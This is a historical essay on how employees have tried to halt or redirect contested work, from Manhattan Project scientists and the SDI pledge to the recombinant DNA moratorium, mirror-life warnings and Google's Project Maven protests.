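Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, played a leading part in starting the American atomic bomb programme. In 1939 he helped to draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped to bring about the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build one before Germany did, and Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi on the design of the first reactor. If Szilard had stopped this work in 1940, he might have delayed the bomb considerably. By the summer of 1945, when he tried to stop the United States from using it on Japan, the project could continue without him.

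### The Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of being a spy. He showed that it was worthless, but they still forbade him to tell anybody why he was going, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

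When Joseph Rotblat left, the Manhattan Project lost one physicist out of a staff of thousands, and because he was ordered to keep quiet, his departure influenced no one else. Rotblat later wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, that the work went on at the same pace even after Hitler's defeat.

Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. Most often they told him that they wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. Kuran's theory of hidden opinions fits this last group, and a public resignation might have shown them that others shared their view. But the group was probably small. Rotblat believed that most scientists had no moral scruples about the project, and *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found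 that virtually none had challenged the building of the bomb before Germany's defeat.

Organised opposition came mainly from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first reactor and worked out how to make plutonium. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) reports that the laboratory's scientists began to think about the bomb's implications once they had finished those tasks. They also had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at other sites, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011). They therefore started to object at about the time they lost the ability to delay the project.

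In June 1945 the Nobel laureate James Franck chaired a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists, including Szilard. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan could make a nuclear arms race impossible to prevent. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, referred the report to Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Within days the four scientists replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Their reply did not address the committee's main worry, the arms race that might follow. In the Interim Committee's *Science Panel's Report*, the four also disclaimed any special competence in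 political and military problems, even though they were recommending military use.

Szilard then tried a petition. The first version, dated 3 July 1945, asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war. *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* records 59 signatures on it. Szilard softened the petition to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. It had 70 signatures, including Szilard's, only eleven more than the first version.

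The Szilard petition made a precise demand of Truman, but its 70 signers did not threaten to stop work if he ignored it. Such a threat would have been weak anyway, because they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workforce of more than 100,000. Twelve of them worked in biology or health, and eleven had "junior" in their job titles. Eugene Wigner had a more important role, but his work leading the design of the plutonium reactors was already done.

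Secrecy made it very hard to recruit at the other sites. Szilard sent copies of his petition to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, but the authorities had banned telephone calls from Chicago to Los Alamos. In his cover letter, he told colleagues that they would have less excuse for silence than the Germans who had failed to protest against Nazi crimes (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). On the same day, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, hoping to find something to use against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

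The petition went to the president through the army. Groves had it classified and made sure that Truman did not see it, according to the broadcaster WGBH. Neither Truman nor Stimson had read it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August, according to the museum page *Szilard Petition*. They might well have ignored it even if they had read it, because the army had successfully tested a bomb on 16 July and needed nothing more from Chicago before using one.

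The army's files contain later lists that label the signers "Important" or "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's petition online with the signers' job titles, infers that officials used the lists to punish the signers. This is only an inference, but the labels suggest that somebody had considered which signers the project could do without.

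Compton also had Daniels poll the laboratory's staff that July. Daniels counted 150 votes, from about two thirds of the academic staff in the groups he polled (Daniels 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
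| Demonstrate it in the United States to Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Opponents of the bombing could point out that 85 per cent had rejected immediate full use, while supporters could reply that 61 per cent had accepted some kind of military action in Japan and only 13 per cent would have ruled out using the bomb in the war. The most popular answer was a "military demonstration", but nobody had defined the term, and an official could have argued that Hiroshima was one. Even a secret ballot is little help to organisers if people can interpret its most popular answer in opposite ways.

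### The May-Johnson bill

The same scientists did much better after the war, although the army still tried to restrict them. The Manhattan District, the army office in charge of the project, wrote to Szilard that the end of fighting had not changed the limits on what he could disclose. But the bomb was no longer secret, and the government had released a technical history of it. The history's closing chapter, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *General Summary*, called for public debate on the political questions the bomb raised.

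In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving military officers help run atomic energy and imposed long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. The House committee considering it at first held only one day of hearings. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos went to Washington to lobby politicians and journalists, and soon formed a federation. Szilard testified against the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had endorsed it, so the younger scientists were also opposing some of the most eminent members of their profession. The bill stalled and Truman withdrew his support. In August 1946 he signed an act sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, which put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians.

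This counts as redirection because the scientists changed the rules for all later work through a law that no general could reverse. They had allies in some of Truman's advisers, who disliked military control in peacetime, and in McMahon, who wanted his own committee to write the law. The act also kept strict secrecy, and the new commission went on making bombs. Still, it is hard to see who else would have reopened the hearings. In July 1945 the scientists had been asking the government, through a channel that Groves controlled, to reverse a nearly complete plan. In October they could speak to anyone, Congress was undecided, and its members needed somebody to explain nuclear energy.

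### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American officials and scientists responded by proposing a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which could be a thousand times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The new Atomic Energy Commission asked its official scientific advisers what to do.

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced" (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested that the United States invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that a test by any nation that broke the pledge would probably be detectable, and that America's existing atomic bombs would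 be enough for retaliation. Their proposal was close to a conditional pledge between governments. The members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report they asked for more work on tactical ones.

People later disputed whether the majority had objected only to the programme's speed. Under questioning in 1954, Oppenheimer conceded that their statement opposed the programme itself, according to the transcript in Time's *National Affairs*.

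The Super's supporters were few but persistent. The commissioner Lewis Strauss wrote in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that he believed he had started the debate with a memorandum to his colleagues. According to Time's *The Atom*, he was the only supporter on the five-member commission until Gordon Dean joined him in November. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes concerted lobbying by a group that included the physicists Edward Teller, Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, the chemist Wendell Latimer, and McMahon, the senator behind the 1946 act.

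In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it could not itself make the final decision on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman referred the question to the secretaries of state and defence and David Lilienthal of the commission. On 31 January 1950 the two secretaries voted to go ahead and Lilienthal voted against. Truman announced the programme that afternoon.

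Teller had wanted the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, for years. Galison and Bernstein report that he spent nearly all of the last year of the war on it, although Hans Bethe, nominally his chief, badly wanted his help with the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer and Bethe let him. Teller used this freedom to push a weapon forward, whereas employees who refuse a task usually want to slow something down. He was also the most consistent person in the debate. Fermi had supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again by early 1947 and turned against it in October 1949. The laboratory experiments on minority influence suggest that such wavering would weaken a group's influence.

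Events as well as arguments helped Teller's group prevail over the advisers. The Soviet test had frightened Washington, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed in January 1950 to spying for the Soviets. Any president might have approved the bomb in those circumstances. The lobbying probably brought the decision forward and made it harder for Truman to consider a pledge with the Soviets first.

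Some scientists then refused to work on the Super, but this caused no obvious delay. Oppenheimer's committee had given a better than even chance of a weapon within five years, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The main obstacle was finding a design that would work, which Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did in 1951. A boycott by the right people might have looked promising earlier, because Teller had estimated in 1944 that the task needed only about 100 scientists and technicians. Teller predicted something like the actual outcome in 1945, when he told Fermi that opponents could at most "retard its completion by some years".

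The supporters of the bomb also did better afterwards. According to Time, Teller got a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, in 1952. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954. York was Livermore's first director, but he came to think the committee's advice had been basically correct.

### The Göttingen manifesto

In 1957, eighteen West German physicists refused to work on a nuclear bomb. Their government was not building one, but it was considering tactical nuclear weapons for its new army. Physicists including Otto Hahn and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker first tried to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, in private, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*. They failed, and on 5 April Chancellor Konrad Adenauer publicly played down such weapons as especially harmless.

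A week later the eighteen went public with the *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957). They asked the country to renounce nuclear weapons of every kind and said that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons. They also said they would keep working on peaceful atomic energy, so they gave up none of their current work.

Only eighteen scientists signed, but they included Hahn, Werner Heisenberg and Max Born, all Nobel laureates. If the government had wanted its own bomb, it would have struggled to find a team of comparable standing. But West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, and any warheads for its army would come from the United States. The scientists' refusal therefore threatened only a possible future programme, and the immediate pressure came from their fame.

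Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, concludes that the physicists' manifesto forced the government to respond and gave later protest movements something to refer to. A national campaign against nuclear weapons followed in 1958. Lorenz also finds that moral responsibility was only one of the physicists' several motives, which included concerns about science policy. Signing mostly benefited them because it made them more prominent, a reward Szilard's colleagues could not expect.

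The government did not change its policy. Adenauer's party won an outright majority that September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to let the army have nuclear-capable weapons, with the Americans keeping control of the warheads. West Germany never built a bomb, but its 1954 promise not to, its dependence on American protection and its later signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty explain that at least as well as the manifesto does. The scientists' refusal might have mattered more if a secret plan for nuclear cooperation with France and Italy had gone further, but Charles de Gaulle dropped it in 1958, soon after he returned to power.

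### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In 1985 scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. The pledge had reached more than 40 campuses by October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Papers Past's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* gives figures for individual departments, and the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* gives a combined figure for the best physics departments.

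| Faculty | Date | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton physics | October 1985 | 42 of 56 (75%) |
| Illinois physics | September 1985 | 53 of 73 (73%) |
| Princeton mathematics | October 1985 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Top 20 physics departments | May 1986 | 57% |
| Harvard physics | October 1985 | about 33% |

These shares are far larger than the 25 per cent at which groups tipped in Centola's experiment. But passing that threshold in physics departments mattered only if the aim was to change physicists' opinions, and most physicists already disliked SDI. To stop the research, the signers would have had to withhold skills that its managers could not find elsewhere.

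The scientists who pledged to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) could not leave it short of applicants. An SDI spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research since the start of 1986 and could fund only about 10 per cent. If the pledge had put off two thirds of those applicants, there would still have been more than three proposals for every grant. These figures come from the programme's own office and do not show whether the best people had applied. But Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the pledge's organisers, also conceded that plenty of scientists were willing to take the money. At Cornell, between a fifth and a quarter of the electrical engineering faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, according to an estimate in Physics Today.

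Another weakness of the boycott was that the scientists who could most easily refuse SDI money were the ones the programme needed least. An SDI official said that very little of its research was basic research, the kind that university physicists do. Most of the money went to government laboratories and companies, where taking the pledge might in effect mean promising to resign. Opponents there circulated a milder letter, which asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. Scientists who refused SDI money still risked losing research funding. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that he was not keen to give research money to outspoken critics of the department's aims.

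The signers mainly wanted to influence Congress. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they argued that well-known universities would lend SDI legitimacy by taking part. The society's *Interface with the Public* points out that anyone who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently.

The campaign may have had some success in Congress. John Kogut claimed in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that it had convinced many members, but he was one of its organisers. Congress did give SDI less than Reagan requested, but it had also cut his request for 1985, before the pledge existed, and it had budget deficits and an arms-control treaty to consider. SDI's budget kept growing for most of the decade, so the campaign seems at most to have helped slow that growth.

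A random survey of 549 physicists, commissioned by the Union of Concerned Scientists, helps to explain the limits of the boycott. The physicists opposed deploying SDI by 62 to 23 per cent but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21 per cent, so the signers were refusing the one part of SDI that most of their profession supported. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI work from the campus but dropped the idea. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared their worries about the programme but warned against pressuring colleagues.

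The software engineer David Parnas's resignation attracted about as much notice as the thousands of signatures. In June 1985 he left a $1,000-a-day job on a panel advising SDI on computing. He argued in a series of short papers that nobody could ever trust the software, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear war. His resignation had more effect than most because he gave a technical reason that politicians could understand, and because he had seen the plans from inside. The panel carried on without him and treated his objection as a problem to solve, reporting that the software was feasible if SDI chose a less centralised design.

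### What these cases can and cannot prove

In most of these cases, the circumstances that made it easy for scientists to object also meant that their objections did little to disrupt the programmes. The Chicago staff had finished their main work, the Göttingen physicists had no bomb programme to leave, and American professors had other sources of money. The people who could have caused a serious delay, at Los Alamos in 1944 or in the weapons laboratories in 1986, mostly kept working. The scientists' clearest success, the defeat of the May-Johnson bill, did not depend on withholding work.

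Nobody tried a walkout by essential staff, so we don't know whether one would have worked. If a dozen physicists working on the plutonium bomb had left with Rotblat, Groves might have lost months or found replacements. He might also have had them arrested, since governments at war have powers over their scientists that few employers have.

The four failures are also too few to show whether a Soviet rival, official secrecy or late timing mattered most, because these often occurred together. Historians have good records of these disputes partly because the scientists were famous. A physicist who turned down a job on the Super, and whose absence delayed the project by six months, may have left no trace. Weapons programmes also don't cover every kind of refusal, since factory workers and biologists have sometimes had direct control over the work in dispute.

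## Factory workers and biologists who halted or redirected work

In the 1970s, employees of three manufacturers tried to change what their companies made or who could use it. Unlike most of the dissenting nuclear scientists, one group, at an engine factory in Scotland, physically controlled equipment that the other side needed and could not easily get elsewhere.

### Polaroid and South Africa

In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a young chemist at Polaroid, and her colleague Ken Williams discovered that South Africa's government was using the company's instant cameras to take photographs for passbooks. Every black South African had to carry one of these 20-page documents, which controlled where the holder could live, work and travel. The two spent two weeks of evenings in the library reading about the system, according to Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In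 Apartheid South Africa*. They then founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which wanted the company to stop all sales in South Africa, condemn apartheid publicly and give its South African profits to African liberation movements. Polaroid would not meet with the group, and on 27 October 1970 the group called for a worldwide boycott.

Hunter and Williams had almost no leverage as workers, because their group was small in a company of thousands and the South African sales did not depend on their laboratory work. Any harm to the company had to come from customers and bad publicity. Polaroid fired Hunter for organising the boycott, as The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* reported. A year later the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1972) claimed that the boycott had cost Polaroid $15 million in sales, but it seems to have reached this figure by adding up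 all the losses the company had admitted. Some of those losses may have occurred because customers had less money to spend on cameras.

The two sides also disagreed about Polaroid's part in the passbooks. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* stated that Polaroid's identification system was producing passbooks for 15 million people, while company figures quoted in the Crimson put its share of passbook photographs at 20 per cent. Executives argued that Polaroid could do more against apartheid by staying in South Africa. According to Boston University's *The US Responds to Apartheid* (2013), both sides agreed that the company's presence made a difference, but not on whether that difference was good.

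Polaroid made some concessions within three months. It said it would stop selling to the South African government, and it asked its local distributor, Frank and Hirsch, to improve the pay and training of black staff. But it kept trading in the country until November 1977, when the press revealed that the distributor had been secretly supplying the government all along. A former Frank and Hirsch employee had copied a delivery note that proved it. Polaroid then ended the distributor's contract.

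The 1970 campaign probably explains the ban on government sales, since Polaroid had faced little pressure over South Africa before. It is a weaker explanation for the withdrawal seven years later, because by then the police had killed hundreds of people in the Soweto uprising and campaigners were pressing many American companies to leave. The earlier promise still mattered, because without it the distributor's sales would have been ordinary business and the delivery note would not have embarrassed anyone.

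### The engines at East Kilbride

In April 1974 the Rolls-Royce plant at East Kilbride, near Glasgow, received four engines for overhaul, and an inspector saw from the paperwork that they belonged to the Chilean air force (IAMAW's *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*). They came from Hawker Hunters, the jets that had bombed the presidential palace in General Augusto Pinochet's coup seven months before. The plant's union members, who had condemned the coup within days after the shop steward Robert Somerville proposed a motion, refused to work on the engines.

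The workers did not need management's agreement, because they could carry out their demand themselves by refusing to work on four engines. Jacobin's *Workers Can Halt the War Machine* (2024) reports that 3,000 union members were involved. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) says that no other factory in the world serviced these engines, so Chile could not send them to a competitor. Rolls-Royce could have disciplined the men, but it would have risked a strike affecting all the plant's other work. The workers kept their jobs and wages. They refused in the same way as the three cluster engineers in the earlier example, but had thousands of colleagues to protect anyone who took part.

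Accounts differ on how the boycott ended. The Herald reports that the men held out for four years, until the engines disappeared overnight in 1978. Workers' Liberty says that the company, the Labour government and union officials pressured the men into giving up the boycott, but that the men fitted the bolts loosely and left the engines outside, unprotected from corrosion. Both accounts could be true if the men officially lifted the ban some time before the engines left.

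The effect on Chile is harder to establish. Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015) makes the claim in its title, and Jacobin's 2018 article says "most" of the air force. But a Hunter has one engine, so four missing engines can directly ground only four aircraft. The larger claims could be true only if many other engines came due for overhaul in those years and Chile had nowhere to send them. Pinochet's former air force chief admitted in a documentary that the boycott significantly reduced his force's capabilities, according to Culture Matters' *Nae Pasaran*. He is a better witness than the workers' supporters because he had no reason to flatter the workers, though he was speaking decades later.

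Arms restrictions also made it hard for Chile to keep its jets flying. Britain stopped approving new arms sales to the junta in 1974, and the United States Congress banned them two years later. Pinochet stayed in power until 1990, but the workers certainly kept four engines out of use and probably weakened the air force. Nobody can say by how much without its maintenance records.

### The Lucas plan

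Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, announced job cuts in 1974. About half of its output was military, according to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*. Shop stewards from different sites and unions had already formed a joint committee, known as a combine. *The Lucas Plan* credits the Labour politician Tony Benn with suggesting that they draw up their own business plan. They worked on it for two years and published it in January 1976.

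The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Steward Committee (1976) wanted to protect its members' jobs and have them make socially useful products. Its plan proposed more than 150 products, including kidney machines, heat pumps and a vehicle for both road and rail. The plan also covered the company's machinery, its workers' skills and the likely markets, so management could not dismiss it as a slogan.

Management rejected it anyway. Official trade unions disliked it too, partly because the combine had bypassed them. The stewards met this opposition even though, according to International Socialism, their combine represented all 13,000 of the company's British workers, more than four times as many as took part at East Kilbride.

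The work at East Kilbride could not happen without the workers, who chose not to do it, whereas the Lucas workers needed executives to pay for new designs, tools and sales staff, and the executives lost nothing by refusing. The combine did have some power to disrupt production. According to the IWW, a labour union, managers feared another big strike like one at the Burnley plant. A strike might have made them postpone redundancies, but it is a poor way to make a company develop a good heat pump, and it is less of a threat to a company that wants fewer workers. Mc Loughlin, in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry*, a history of the dispute, gives the number of redundancies as about 5,000.

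The plan had more influence outside Lucas. Mc Loughlin notes that the left of the Labour Party praised it. Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leaders, lost his job at Lucas in 1981 and went to work for London's city government, which set up workshops where residents could develop their own products. Heat pumps and hybrid engines, which the stewards had proposed, have since become ordinary products, but other companies developed them for their own reasons. Their success shows that the stewards had good ideas, but not that they redirected anything.

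### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists have an advantage over most factory workers because they choose many of their own experiments. In the early 1970s they developed recombinant DNA, a method of joining DNA from different species and growing it in bacteria. It might produce drugs such as insulin, but a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and make people ill. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment by John Morrow, which put animal DNA into bacteria, increased both the fears and the commercial interest.

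In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford brought a small group together at MIT. Their letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asked colleagues to hold off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from tumour viruses, until an international conference could assess the dangers. Only eleven people signed it, but they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method these experiments used. Cohen also supplied other laboratories with one of the small loops of DNA the method required, and he had asked recipients to promise not to do certain risky experiments. A few scientists thus controlled a material that other laboratories needed, as well as having their colleagues' respect. Many researchers protested against the letter, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and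 Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975, joined by lawyers and journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the meeting contentious and gruelling, but the scientists agreed to restart most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and researchers would not do the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. It began relaxing the rules within three years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

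The scientists deserve much of the credit for this change. NIH set up its advisory committee on recombinant DNA in October 1974, less than three months after Berg asked for one in his letter. Officials might have written rules eventually, but they acted when they did because the researchers asked.

### Who was missing from Asilomar

Critics object that the scientists decided too much among themselves. An article that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the fiftieth anniversary argues that Asilomar's real legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation that may win the public's acquiescence without giving it a say. The organisers left biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, although, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), the research had revived memories of Nazi eugenics.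 Scientists also had an interest in keeping lawmakers out. When Congress considered bills to regulate the work in 1977 and 1978, many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

Berg later replied that the public trusted the conference because the people raising the alarm had the most to gain from continuing the work. His defenders add that a few days' meeting could settle questions of laboratory safety but not the future of human genetics, and that NIH later put members of the public on its committee. They also say the work turned out to be safe, so a stricter law would have delayed useful drugs for little benefit.

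That last argument relies on hindsight, since nobody at Asilomar could know how the experiments would turn out. There is also some evidence that the scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to review them. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

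### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

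Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread uncontrollably. They thought building one would take at least another decade. The group of 38 included researchers who had once hoped to build one themselves. They asked funders not to support that goal and wanted governments to ban the work, along with making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. Work on individual mirror molecules, which can be used to make long-lasting drugs, would remain unrestricted.

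The authors had few people to persuade. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that federal support for creating mirror life had consisted of two grants in 2019, together worth nearly $4 million. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the authors believe nobody is actively trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for it. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments as steps towards government action.

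Governments and international bodies responded the next year. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks extraordinarily high in March 2026, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has backed a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A researcher who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose existing grants and be denied new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

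This ban is limited. Universities that take federal life-science money must report prohibited research paid for by others, but the policy only encourages institutions without such money to apply similar checks. It also exempts most work done only on computers. Agencies had 180 days, until January 2027, to write detailed rules. The ban's origins make it harder to say how much the scientists achieved. The policy came from an executive order on research that makes germs more dangerous, and mirror organisms appear only in a footnote. The 2024 warning is the most likely reason for the footnote, but the scientists did not have to win the larger argument about dangerous research.

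Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, is among those who consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. In a poll of professionals described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, 27 per cent supported prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror organisms, 31 per cent opposed it and 42 per cent were unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation.

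### Why the biologists' pauses held

In 1974, the people doing recombinant DNA work were easy to keep track of. The technology was only a few years old and the leading researchers knew each other, as Katja Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar. A moratorium is also more likely to hold when a field has few laboratories. If each laboratory has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that all of them comply for the year is 82 per cent with 20 laboratories and 13 per cent with 200.

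Shared norms and funding made biologists unlikely to break the moratorium or the NIH rules that replaced it. Biologists win recognition by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach to colleagues, editors and grant committees. Under the NIH rules, a laboratory that didn't comply could also lose its funding. A private company with its own funds and no wish to publish would have risked much less.

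The biologists also lost little by waiting. No company was selling a product made with recombinant DNA in 1974, and Stanford still applied for a patent on the method that November, during the moratorium. Researchers would give up even less by not making mirror bacteria because, as Adamala and colleagues point out, chemists can make the useful mirror molecules in other ways. The forum proposal for a conditional pledge by AI researchers drew inspiration from mirror life, but frontier AI companies already earn billions from the work that the pledge would interrupt.

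The restraint on mirror life has not faced a real test, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium. The biologists of 1974 could have done the forbidden experiments immediately, but they had to wait only seven months for a meeting that let most of the work restart. With mirror life, scientists have to hold back indefinitely while the work gets easier. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled an ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cell that could copy its genome and divide for a few generations. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life could be possible in 10 to 30 years.

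If 20 laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of breaking the moratorium every year, it has only a 13 per cent chance of surviving a decade. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some scientists may go ahead because they doubt the danger or think they can contain it, and that others might want a weapon. They therefore recommend that the United States start on laws and treaties now and work with China in particular, because a single successful experiment could make the harm impossible to stop.

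## Campaigns inside Google, Microsoft and Amazon, 2018 to 2025

From 2018, thousands of engineers at Google, Microsoft and Amazon tried to get a say in who could buy the technology they built. Engineers at these companies mostly build what their executives have agreed to sell, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA research chose and ran their own experiments. The best-known campaigns were about work for armies, police forces and governments.

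### Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 to get software that could pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because its drones recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google agreed that September to help build the software and told few of its employees. Some who found out argued about it on internal message boards early in 2018. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), workers also leaked information to journalists, whose reports appeared in March, and an open letter followed.

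The letter asked Google to cancel the contract and to promise publicly that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022, *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*). Counts of the signatures differ, probably because people kept adding their names. *Activism by the AI Community* gives 3,000 for April, while *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) gives 5,000 for May. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so between 3.5 and 6 per cent signed. In April, executives discussed the contract with some of the employees who wrote the letter, in front of the staff, but this did not calm the staff, and about a dozen employees resigned.

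Nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all the company's other machines. Google needed one to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secret government work. The refusal threatened its chance of winning the Defense Department's $10 billion JEDI cloud contract, which was much larger than Maven. The nine made up about 0.01 per cent of the workforce, but they probably worried managers more than their number suggests. Boag and colleagues report that the company did not want to alienate such influential people or go around them. The refusal did not keep Google out of secret work for good, though. The company announced an air-gapped version of its cloud in 2021 and has since won permission to store top-secret American data.

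On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out the following year. A week later Google published its AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that breaks international norms, but allowed other military work such as cybersecurity and training. The employees had asked for an immediate cancellation and a complete ban on technology for war, so they got a weaker version of both. In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, citing the new principles and its lack of some security approvals the contract required.

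Staff pressure is the best explanation for Google's decision on Maven, since the Pentagon wanted to continue and the bad publicity came largely from employees. But giving up Maven also cost Google little. Google had told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Leaked emails showed that it was worth $15 million or more and that the company hoped for $250 million a year, which would have been under 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's revenue in 2018. Boag and colleagues cite the union organiser Jane McAlevey, who teaches that the more a concession costs the employer, the more power workers need to win it.

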